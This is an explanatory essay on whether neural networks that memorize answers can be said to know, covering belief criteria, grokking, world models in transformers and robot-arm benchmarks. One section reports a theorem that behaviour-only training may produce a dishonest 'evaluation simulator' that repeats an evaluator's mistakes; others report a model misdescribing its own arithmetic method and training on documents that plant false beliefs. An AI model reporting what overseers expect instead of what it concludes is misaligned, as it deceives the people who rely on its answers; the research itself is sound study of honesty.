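When the full-table robot reads the code correctly, its success seems apt. Sosa understands a competence as a disposition, with some basis in the agent, to succeed in suitable conditions. The robot is disposed to find the parcel whatever the code is, the basis of this disposition is the list it carries, and the list explains today's success. So Sosa's theory treats the two robots alike, even though it defines competence partly by what is inside the agent.

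Remembering is a competence in people, so anyone who denies that reading from a list is a competence would need a reason to treat the robot's stored entries differently. Sosa's definition of competence, as stated here, also doesn't exclude a table that someone filled in correctly by chance. Such a table would be just as reliable as the engineer's copy, much as Irina was reliable once she had her fault. To exclude it, the definition would have to require that a competence have a suitable history.

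### What would count as a belief inside a language model

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), start from a system's inner states. A language model's output may be a poor guide to what it believes, so researchers look for a pattern in its internal activity that marks sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating such a pattern as a belief:

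- Accuracy: the pattern is generally right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern in producing its output, so that changing the pattern changes what the model does.

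In the full-table robot, the obvious candidate is the entry it has just looked up. The entry is accurate, and the robot uses it, since changing the entry for 4,571 to door 5 would send the robot to door 5. The entries are also coherent, since each code has exactly one door, but nothing in the robot keeps them that way. Suppose a second table lists, for each code, whether door 3 is empty. If the first table's entry were changed to door 5, the second table would still imply that the parcel was behind door 3, but the robot would go to door 5. Uniformity is hard to apply to a robot that deals with only one subject.

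Block's machine does worse, because it stores whole conversations and has no internal state that marks any sentence as true. Its replies may be accurate and coherent, but only because the programmers chose them to be. It therefore seems to fail before we can apply the criteria, because it has no state that could be the belief.

These criteria can distinguish Block's machine from a speaker with the same behaviour, which no condition on behaviour could do. They are less decisive about the warehouse robots, whose task is so narrow that a single correct entry does most of what a belief would do. They are also criteria for belief rather than knowledge, since a state could meet all four and the belief could still be false on a particular occasion, or true by luck.

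### Training that sees only behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on an AI agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the agent considers most likely given what it has observed. A football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes may honestly make the wrong call. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, however, honest and truthful answers are the same. Developers could therefore aim for honesty by rewarding truthful answers, if they could always recognize them.

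The theorem assumes the following:

- The agent gets a reward when its answer matches the best guess of an evaluator, which may be a person or a machine.
- The evaluator is right in every situation that the developers use for training.
- The evaluator is wrong in at least one other situation.
- The training is indifferent between all agents that do as well as possible in the training situations. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

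Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that says what the evaluator would believe, in training and everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator, and it is a more general version of the dishonest reporter that Christiano and colleagues worried about. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes, and that each question asks for the value of one variable.

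An example from the warehouse illustrates the proof. A robot reads a code and reports which door the parcel is behind. A supervisor checks the report by dividing only the last two digits of the code by 8 and taking the remainder. This works whenever the hundreds digit is even, because 200 is a multiple of 8. When the hundreds digit is odd, the supervisor's answer is always off by four. For 4,571, the supervisor divides 71 and gets door 7, but the parcel is behind door 3.

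Now suppose the training uses only the 5,000 codes with an even hundreds digit. The supervisor makes no mistakes on these codes, so the feedback is perfect. One robot learns to report where the parcel is, and another learns to report what the supervisor will calculate. They give the same answer to every training code, so they get the same reward. If nothing else in the training favors one over the other, it may produce either. But they give different answers to all of the other 5,000 codes. For 4,571, the second robot will report door 7 even if it has worked out that the parcel is behind door 3.

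Adding those codes to the training wouldn't help unless the supervisor learned to check them properly. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that does as well as possible is dishonest. In the warehouse, the robot would get the most reward by repeating the supervisor's mistakes.

This case resembles the table argument in that two systems behave identically in every situation under consideration, so that behaviour alone gives no reason to favour one over the other. But the computing robot and the full-table robot agree about all 10,000 codes, whereas the honest robot and the simulator agree about only half of them, so their policies would make two different tables. A tester who knew where the parcels were could expose the simulator with a single code. The developers can't do this because they lack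 that knowledge, whereas the table argument would still hold for a tester who knew everything about both robots' behaviour.

The two arguments also address different questions. The table argument leaves open what a system knows. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and ask whether the agent reports those beliefs. Their honest agent and their simulator can have the same beliefs and differ only in their goals. Friedl and colleagues allow the causal model to be implicit in the agent's behavior, so a complete table might count as having beliefs on their account.

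The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. It shows that a simulator is possible, but not how likely one is. Real training methods can favour one policy over another that earns almost the same reward, as they did in CoinRun when a few coins were out of place. Developers would need some reason to expect their method to favour honesty in the same way. They could also look for evidence beyond the answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback with interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, and the theorem doesn't rule out that this could work.

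## Experiments that tell memorizing from computing

Trained neural networks are usually easier to test for memorizing than a robot with a complete table. Their training examples cover only some of the possible cases, so a network that has only stored them should do badly on the rest. Researchers can also examine a network's internals to try to work out how it gets its answers.

### Fitting random labels

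Image-recognition networks often get every training image right. To test whether this requires learning a rule, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one, which left no rule to learn. One frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. A network with about 1.65 million parameters (its weights and similar numbers) still learned the assigned label of every training image. On new images it was right 9.78 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

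With the true labels, the same network also got every training image right, but it then recognized 86 to 89 per cent of new images. So a perfect training score doesn't show whether a network has learned to recognize frogs or only stored arbitrary labels. Training also differed little between the two tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for both, and the random labels took only moderately longer to learn. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

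A network can also learn the pattern in the true labels while memorizing the random ones. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and their accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network only on images with random labels sometimes helps it learn later from new images. The network had learned regularities in the images, but no rule connecting them to the labels, because there was none.

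### How many bits a network can store

It is harder to tell what a language model has memorized, because a model that reproduces a training text may not have stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that saw the value of 2¹⁰⁰ in training. If asked for the value later, the model may calculate it.

They therefore measure memorization by compression. A model has memorized something about a text if it allows a shorter encoding of the text than general patterns in the language would allow. In the notation used earlier for mutual information, the amount is

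H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

where X is the training data, Θ stands for the general patterns and Θ̂ is the trained model.

Random data have no general patterns to learn, so whatever a model retains about them is memorized. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences of 64 symbols, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each symbol therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. The models stored small collections completely. With larger collections, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

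This is a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also found about 2 bits, for a small set of extra parameters added to an existing language model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in its own transformers. Even at that rate, a network with 40,000 parameters could hold the full 30,000-bit warehouse table.

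With real text, the models memorized individual passages until they were roughly full, and began to do better on new passages only after that. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store every passage separately has to find what the passages have in common. When the training set was large enough, the models could complete training passages from their openings about as often as passages they had never seen, so completing a training passage was no evidence that a model had stored it.

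### A network that learned to add

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest case of a network going from storing answers to computing them. The task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and, if the total was 113 or more, subtract 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

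The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. Little seemed to change for thousands of epochs, or passes through the training sums. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The training data didn't include the answers to the unseen sums, so the network can't have retrieved them from a stored list.

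Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was doing instead. It treats each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock face with 113 marks. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past the top of the clock takes care of the subtraction. The network uses five such clocks, on which the hand moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks for each unit. For the clock with *k* marks per unit, the angle for the number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The calculation has three steps:

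1. The network converts *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. It combines them by the standard trigonometric identities, such as cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), adds up the scores from the five clocks and picks the highest.

The cosine is 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. A single clock would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For 55 + 71, on the clock with 14 marks per unit, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and 21 scores 0.998. If the scores from all five clocks are added with equal weight, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only about 1.4.

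Several tests support this account. The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from its output, but improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

### When storing gave way to computing

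Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training sums with the five frequencies removed, so it is low if the network can produce the answers from memory alone. Restricted loss is the network's error with only those frequencies kept, so it falls as the network learns the algorithm.

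During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training error, which suggests that the network was storing the sums. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network increasingly relied on the algorithm even for sums it had stored, but its results on both seen and unseen sums hardly changed. It started getting the unseen sums right only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when it lost most of what it had stored. For thousands of epochs, a tester who looked only at the answers would have taken the network for a lookup table while the algorithm was already forming inside it.

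The network had enough room to store every answer, so a lack of space doesn't explain why it started computing. It has about 226,000 parameters, and the answers to all 12,769 sums amount to about 87,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could store the whole table nine times, and at 0.78 bits about twice. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero throughout training. The algorithm needs smaller weights than the stored sums do, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never learned to handle unseen sums.

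Later work largely supports this explanation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, researchers made successful predictions by treating grokking as a competition between a mechanism that stores answers and one that computes them. One prediction was "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general method when it continues training on too few examples. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also describes a competition, in this case between the time a network needs to memorize and the time it needs to generalize.

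Networks add in different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) discusses two algorithms that researchers have found, called Clock and Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions are versions of a single abstract algorithm. In either case, a network that gets every unseen sum right is computing, but you can't tell from its answers which algorithm it uses.

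The main limitation of this research is its scale. Nanda and colleagues worked out by hand how a tiny network did a single task. Their two measures also require knowing the final algorithm, so nobody could have used them to predict what the network would learn.

### Stored sums inside a language model

A larger network may use both stored results and computation in a single answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the total is near 92. Another works out the last digit exactly, using the stored result that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95, without a huge table of sums or the method children learn at school.

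The model is therefore a little like the man with Levesque's pamphlet, who looks up sums of single digits as part of a longer procedure. The model also uses its stored result for 6 and 9 when nobody has asked it to add. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, and the stored result helped the model predict that this one would end at minute 45. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that a journal's 36th volume came out in 1995. When researchers replaced the stored result with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

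Asking the model would not have revealed how it adds. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the last digits and carried the 1, as taught in school, but it had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what happens in the model, and some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Researchers also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Changing a network's surroundings is a much quicker way to answer most questions about what it has stored.

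### Taxi routes with forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The transformers were given no map. One learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

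All three did very well on new pairs of places. The network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The table shows the share of valid routes for different chances of a detour at each turn.

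| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The two networks with the most efficient routes almost always failed after a few wrong turns. The third did much better, having been trained on far more of the unusual places a detour can lead. But even this network often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, although the same turns are possible from there either way. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They concluded that none of the networks had recovered the real street map.

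In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and found that the network did contain an accurate map. They could tell from this activity which intersection the taxi had reached, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn suited the new position more often than not.

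The network sometimes loses track of which intersection the taxi is at. It represents thousands of intersections by overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, if the taxi is still far from its destination, the pattern for the current intersection gets weaker and another may replace it. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Taxis are very rarely still far from their destination so late in the training routes, but detours make this common.

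This explanation is probably incomplete. Beckmann and colleagues repeated a harsh version of the detour test, which mostly forces the legal turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The network reached its destination in 63.1 per cent of rides. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the figure to 71.9 per cent, eliminating only about a quarter of the failures. The best of the other networks they tested, which had also learned to predict its own next internal state, reached its destination in 78.5 per cent of rides, so none of the networks fully passes.

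Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections from the activity of the network trained on shortest routes, and that network never completed the detour test. It did represent the direction of its destination, so it had learned more than a list of routes. But it seems to have lacked the detailed map that the random-walk network had and sometimes used incorrectly.

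### Robot arms that reach for the old place

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. The models that control the arm learn from 50 demonstrations of each task, and many succeed in more than 90 per cent of tests. But the tests hardly differ from the demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the tests by moving or altering objects, rewording instructions, setting new tasks in familiar scenes and replacing the surroundings.

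The tests covered three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When objects moved, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90 per cent to zero. π0.5 did a little better, succeeding 38 per cent of the time in one group of tasks. Success rates fell similarly on new tasks, even those made up of familiar parts. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could also turn the stove on failed when told to do one and then the other.

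The arms often repeated the movement from training. When the salad dressing was missing, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movement even when the instruction was "xxx". Zhou and colleagues describe these as individual examples and don't report how often they happened, but the examples fit the overall results well.

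A newer model does much better on new tasks. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used trial and error, without demonstrations, to train a language model that reasons in words before each movement. It succeeded in 57.4 per cent of new tasks in familiar scenes, compared with 0.75 per cent for π0.5. But it succeeded in only 74.4 per cent of the original LIBERO tasks.

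The comparison on new tasks may understate π0.5's ability. Tang and colleagues took its score from earlier results, and Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that scores on these tasks depend on which instruction the model receives. In an independent test that used the instruction written for the new task, π0.5 succeeded about 26 per cent of the time. That is still a steep fall, but it means some of the apparent memorizing came from the test setup.

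### What success and failure reveal

If a system fails after a change by doing what would have been right before it, that is good evidence that the system stored the action. An arm that closes where the bottle used to be is clearly repeating an earlier movement. An illegal turn after a detour is weaker evidence, because a network with an accurate map can also make one if it loses track of its position. As in the coin experiment, even a repeated action shows only which part of the behaviour is fixed.

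Success on a changed test may show very little if the right action stays the same. A robot arm that ignores its instructions will do equally well when someone rewords them, and one that ignores the colour of a bottle will do well when someone repaints it. Singh and Kanjilal note that OpenVLA scores 52 per cent overall on LIBERO-PRO without solving any of the tests with moved objects or new tasks. An overall score, such as the 62.2 per cent that *Beyond Which* (2026) reports for another model, is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

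Singh and Kanjilal's own model, RageVLA, has an average success rate of 55 per cent on the tests with moved objects or new tasks, where six earlier models averaged between 0 and 11 per cent. In one group of tasks, its success rate is 94 per cent after objects have moved. They trained it on about 130,000 simulated demonstrations, with nearly every object in a new place each time. None of these layouts came from LIBERO-PRO, but the training covered so many positions that the model might have succeeded by repeating a stored movement that happened to fit.

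One part of RageVLA works out where the objects are and passes a list of their positions to the part that controls the arm. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled these positions but left the camera images unchanged, the success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. So the arm's movements depend on the positions the model computes for the objects, unlike those of the arm that reached for the missing bottle.

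This is good evidence of tracking, but it doesn't show that the model computes its movements. A robot that looked up a stored movement for each position would also fail if given the wrong positions, just as the full-table robot would open the wrong door if given the wrong code. Testing the model at positions missing from its training might tell lookup from computation, but the training put objects almost everywhere the arm could reach.

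## Whether a memorizing network knows

Even if RageVLA looks up a stored movement for each position, it might still know where the bottle is, just as a robot with a full table might know where the parcel is. But networks store things as different as capital cities, sums and arm movements, and the conditions philosophers have proposed for knowledge give different results for them.

### Capitals learned by heart

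Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have memorized it. They couldn't have worked it out, and someone who tried might well have chosen Sydney. So a network that has memorized the answer can know it too, provided its answer depends on which city is the capital.

The network's answer depends on the fact through the text used to train it. Australia made Canberra its capital, so people wrote that Canberra was the capital. Developers trained the network on that text, and its weights now produce the answer "Canberra". If Australia had chosen Melbourne, people would have written "Melbourne", and the network would have learned that instead. Its answer is therefore sensitive to the fact, provided that the imagined difference comes before the training.

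A network trained on random labels lacks the first step in this chain. With ten categories, about one frog picture in ten gets the label "frog" by chance. The network stores that label as firmly as any other, but it is right only by coincidence, because it would have learned the same label if the picture had shown a ship.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence for the later steps. The researchers trained a language model on 40,000 AI-written documents that all supported a false claim, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They repeated this with 24 claims. The model then tended to rely on the false claim even in practical tasks unlike the documents, such as writing code for a smart oven, though less so when the claim was absurd.

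The experiment also shows that a network can learn false text as easily as true text. It can still know capitals, just as people can know what they read in an encyclopedia even though they would also have believed a misprint. But its knowledge can be no better than its sources. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a network inherits a dependence on the facts from its training texts only if people corrected those texts against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive. Writers of propaganda also correct their texts, but to suit an audience or a party. If a network learned a true statement from propaganda that would have contained it even if it were false, the network would be in the same position as Edmund, whose friend lied to him about the ice.

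A memorizing network may also fail Nozick's adherence condition. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues point out in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) that a language model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but answer "Hamburg" when the wording changes. Such a model seems to have stored a sentence without the fact it expresses. It fails adherence because it would give a wrong answer in slightly different circumstances, even though the fact was the same.

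### Holding the weights fixed

Now suppose Australia moves its capital to Melbourne after training has ended. The network will still answer "Canberra", because nothing that happens in Australia can now affect its weights. As with the thermostat and its designers, whether the network counts as knowing depends on when the imagined change happens.

| Condition | The capital differs before training | The capital changes after training |
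|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Met, if the texts follow the fact | Not met |
| Safety | Met, if the texts could not easily have been wrong | Met only if such a change could not easily have happened |
| Success in altered environments | Met, if each test includes new training | Not met |

Reynolds calls the dependence in the middle column "derivative" and contrasts it with "live" dependence, which requires a way for new facts to reach the system's current answers. A network with fixed weights meets this requirement only if it can search for new information or someone supplies it.

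The fact in question often determines which column to use. Moving a capital takes years of public planning, so in the closest situations where Melbourne is the capital today, people were probably writing about the move before the training ended. A football club can dismiss its coach overnight, so in the closest situations where the club has a different coach, the change may well have come last week, after the training ended. The network can therefore know the capital without knowing who coaches the team, even if it answers both questions correctly.

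*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,511 questions about posts and ownerships that change often. One model, whose training data ended in September 2022, named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro. Where nobody has replaced the person the model names, its answer is true but may be unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been false. Similarly, a traveller who has had no news for two years may be right about who coaches his team, but most people would say that he doesn't know.

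### Thirty per cent of an addition table

At one stage, the network that learned to add on a clock with 113 marks had stored about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and did badly on the rest. One of the stored sums was 55 + 71 = 13. Because this is a necessary truth, sensitivity can't be tested, and the stored answer is automatically safe if we consider only this sum. It also doesn't matter that the weights are fixed, because the answers to sums don't change.

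We can still rule out luck by including nearby questions, even if these are only the other stored sums. Imagine a second network that trained on the same 3,830 sums with random answers. About 34 of those answers, or one in 113, would be right. Suppose 55 + 71 is among them, so that both networks answer 13. On the other stored sums, the first network is always right and the second is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

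Adding the unseen sums has a different effect. If the first network guesses when it has no stored answer, its success rate over the whole table is

0.30 + 0.70/113 ≈ 0.31,

so it now fails as well, and only a network that computes the sums passes. This seems too strict a test of whether the network knows what 55 + 71 is, for the same reason that a child can know one product and get the next one wrong. It is a reasonable test of whether the network can add.

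Arithmetic also differs from geography in how a system can correct itself. Reynolds notes that a proof or formal check can expose a mathematical error without new observations of the world. A network that could only output its stored sums could not make such a check, but it could if it were given a calculator.

### What a stored movement is about

A robot arm that repeats a stored movement doesn't know where the bottle is if it would have reached for the same place wherever the bottle was. In practice this is a matter of degree. Zhou and colleagues found that two of their three models stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while the third still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. The gripper has some room for error, so a stored movement may still work after a small shift, and success within that range isn't good evidence that the arm tracks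 the bottle.

In a kitchen where nobody ever moves the bottle, the arm's action is safe but insensitive, like the action of the robot that always opens door 3. The arm knows at most where bottles usually stand.

But the movement also has to suit the bottle's shape. The people who demonstrated it opened the gripper wide enough for that bottle, and would have opened it wider for a thicker one. The stored movement can therefore depend on the bottle's shape and still be useless as evidence of where the bottle is now, so we have to ask about each fact separately.

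An arm that relies on stored movements need not be limited to one place either. Singh and Kanjilal generated RageVLA's training data by recording how the gripper moved relative to each object in human demonstrations, then transferring that motion to wherever they had put the object. When they tested RageVLA with the target object moved by 28 centimetres, it still succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time. An arm could do this by memorizing a single way of grasping a bottle and applying it at the bottle's current position, which it would still have to track.

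### The case for counting stored answers

There is a case for saying that a memorizing network knows things. It can store a fact reliably and return it on request, and the fact itself is part of why the network gives that answer. We say that people who meet these conditions know the fact, even if they can't remember where they learned it.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adds a condition on what happens inside the network. It argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Roughly, Davies requires that a single inner state cause all the responses that draw on the same piece of information. A network would meet this condition if one state caused its answers to both "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which country has Canberra as its capital?". A table with a separate entry for each question would not, even if every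 entry was correct. So this defence covers only some memorizing networks.

### Whether a network can use what it has stored

Critics can reply that networks often fail this test. A language model that has learned from its training that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to say who Bob's wife is, though someone who knew that Alice was married to Bob surely could. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model with a billion parameters almost never succeeded at such reversals after ordinary training.

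Ma and colleagues raised the success rate to 50 per cent by changing the training data. But success doesn't show that the model has a unified grasp of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined networks that had learned to answer in both directions and found evidence suggesting that they stored the two directions as separate entries. On Davies's condition, such a network would have two pieces of tacit knowledge where a person seems to have one.

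A model can also fail to combine two facts. For instance, it may have learned who directed a film and where that director was born, but fail to answer where the film's director was born. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes this failure to the way training usually stores a new fact, which lets the model give it as an answer but not reason about it further. When facts were stored in a more suitable form, the model combined them with others more often than it did facts it had learned earlier. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that letting a model reason in words before it answers also helps with multi-step problems, though strict reversals remained hard.

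People's memories have similar gaps. Many can recite the alphabet but struggle to say it backwards, and a language student may recognize a foreign word without being able to recall it. These gaps suggest that we should be careful about which facts we credit someone with knowing, but they don't show that the person knows nothing.

When Slocum and colleagues edited a model's weights to change particular associations and make it accept a false claim, the model often picked up one consequence of the claim without the others. Models trained on varied documents applied the claim much more widely, including in estimates and plans several steps removed from it. Even then, a model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The objection is therefore strong against networks that have stored isolated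 sentences, and much weaker against networks that can use a stored fact in many tasks.

### Whether knowing requires being able to correct oneself

Another objection is that a network with fixed weights can't detect when the world has changed. Reynolds sets out what this requires. Evidence of the change must reach the system, and the system must be able to detect that its answer doesn't fit. The check must not repeat the original mistake. The mismatch must be specific enough to guide a response, and the response must improve the answer in time.

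He applies these requirements to the whole system in use, including the network and any search tools, sensors or human reviewers. A user who points out a mistake can get a better answer for the rest of that conversation, but if the network keeps no record of the correction, the next conversation starts from the old answer.

The ability to correct an answer isn't obviously part of knowing it. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting new memories, yet they still know the capitals they learned as children. If asked who the president is, they may name someone who left office long ago. We take this to show that they can't keep up with facts that change, not that they never knew anything, and the same seems right for the network.

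### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues compared five philosophical definitions of knowledge and adapted each to language models:

- True belief, where the model must also accept what follows from the belief and nothing that contradicts it.
- Justified true belief, where the model or its developers can give a rationale for the answer.
- Knowledge as a basic notion that nothing simpler can define, which they interpret as membership of a model's "knowledge bank".
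- Belief that comes from intellectual virtue, which means roughly that the model arrives at the answer by aiming at the truth.
- Belief that helps the model make correct and relevant predictions.

The list omits sensitivity and safety. Fierro and colleagues attribute justified true belief to Nozick, but his own theory replaced justification with tracking.

They also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The definition in terms of virtue was the most popular among the philosophers, with 62 per cent agreeing with it, while 47 per cent agreed with justified true belief. Of the computer scientists, 57 per cent agreed with each definition. The groups differed more over whether language models know anything.

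| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Can they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

These figures are a rough guide at best. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the respondents may not be typical of either profession. Eleven per cent of about 53 philosophers is only six people. The survey also dates from 2024, and the respondents had in mind much weaker models than today's.

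Fierro and colleagues propose tests that are more useful than the vote, and they tried some of them on a small model, Llama 3 8B, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. According to its answers, platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but mammals don't lay eggs. The model failed the strict test for true belief, which allows no contradiction. It passed the test for useful belief, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals. It also passed the test for justified belief, because it could explain step by step why a platypus is a mammal.

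A network that has only stored its answers could do well on some of these tests. For Fierro and colleagues, one kind of justification is a training text that clearly states the fact, so an investigator who found that text could justify a memorized answer. The test for virtue is harder, because they suggest checking whether the model distinguishes reliable training data from unreliable data, and a network that stored everything alike could not do that.

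### Testing answers when nobody knows the truth

Two proposals from 2026 offer ways to assess language models without first deciding whether the models know anything. In one, Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean the pattern of support that makes a system likely to be right. He predicts that each kind of support will help mainly with the questions that need it. In medicine, for example, access to records should help a model answer questions about treatment guidelines, while a measuring tool should help with questions about a particular patient's current state. He has tried his method only on simulated data, so the prediction is unconfirmed. If it holds, it will help explain why a memorizing network does well on stable, well-documented facts and badly on new ones.

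Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, draw on Nozick, Sosa and Williamson for a test that doesn't require a correct answer to compare against. Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. Vardi and Sedoc repeat the question, then reword it or reverse the order of the options. Next they narrow it, say to engineering students, and finally broaden or shift it, say to high-school students. They grade warrant on four levels, from none if the recommendation changes under repetition or rewording to strong if it survives every change.

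Across 100 questions, the number of recommendations with strong warrant ranged from 9 for the weakest OpenAI model tested to 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Warrant often didn't match the models' stated confidence. Two models were 100 per cent confident about whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 tickets for one with 1,000, but changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded. For six of the seven models, people who answered the same questions tended to agree more with each other when the model's warrant was stronger.

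Rewording a question is a good way to expose answers that depend on a particular wording, including many memorized ones. But the fact being asked about stays the same, so a network that had stored the same outdated or mistaken opinion for every version of the question would get strong warrant. Agreement with people can't rule this out either, because a network might have memorized a popular opinion.

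### What to ask a network that has only stored its answers

When eliciting latent knowledge, we can therefore ask a memorizing network only about what it has stored and the limits of that store. If it has stored part of a table for addition modulo 113, we can elicit the answer that 55 + 71 is 13, but not a rule of addition, because it has none. If it has stored the name of last year's coach, we can't elicit the new coach's name, but we might be able to elicit that its answer is likely to be out of date.

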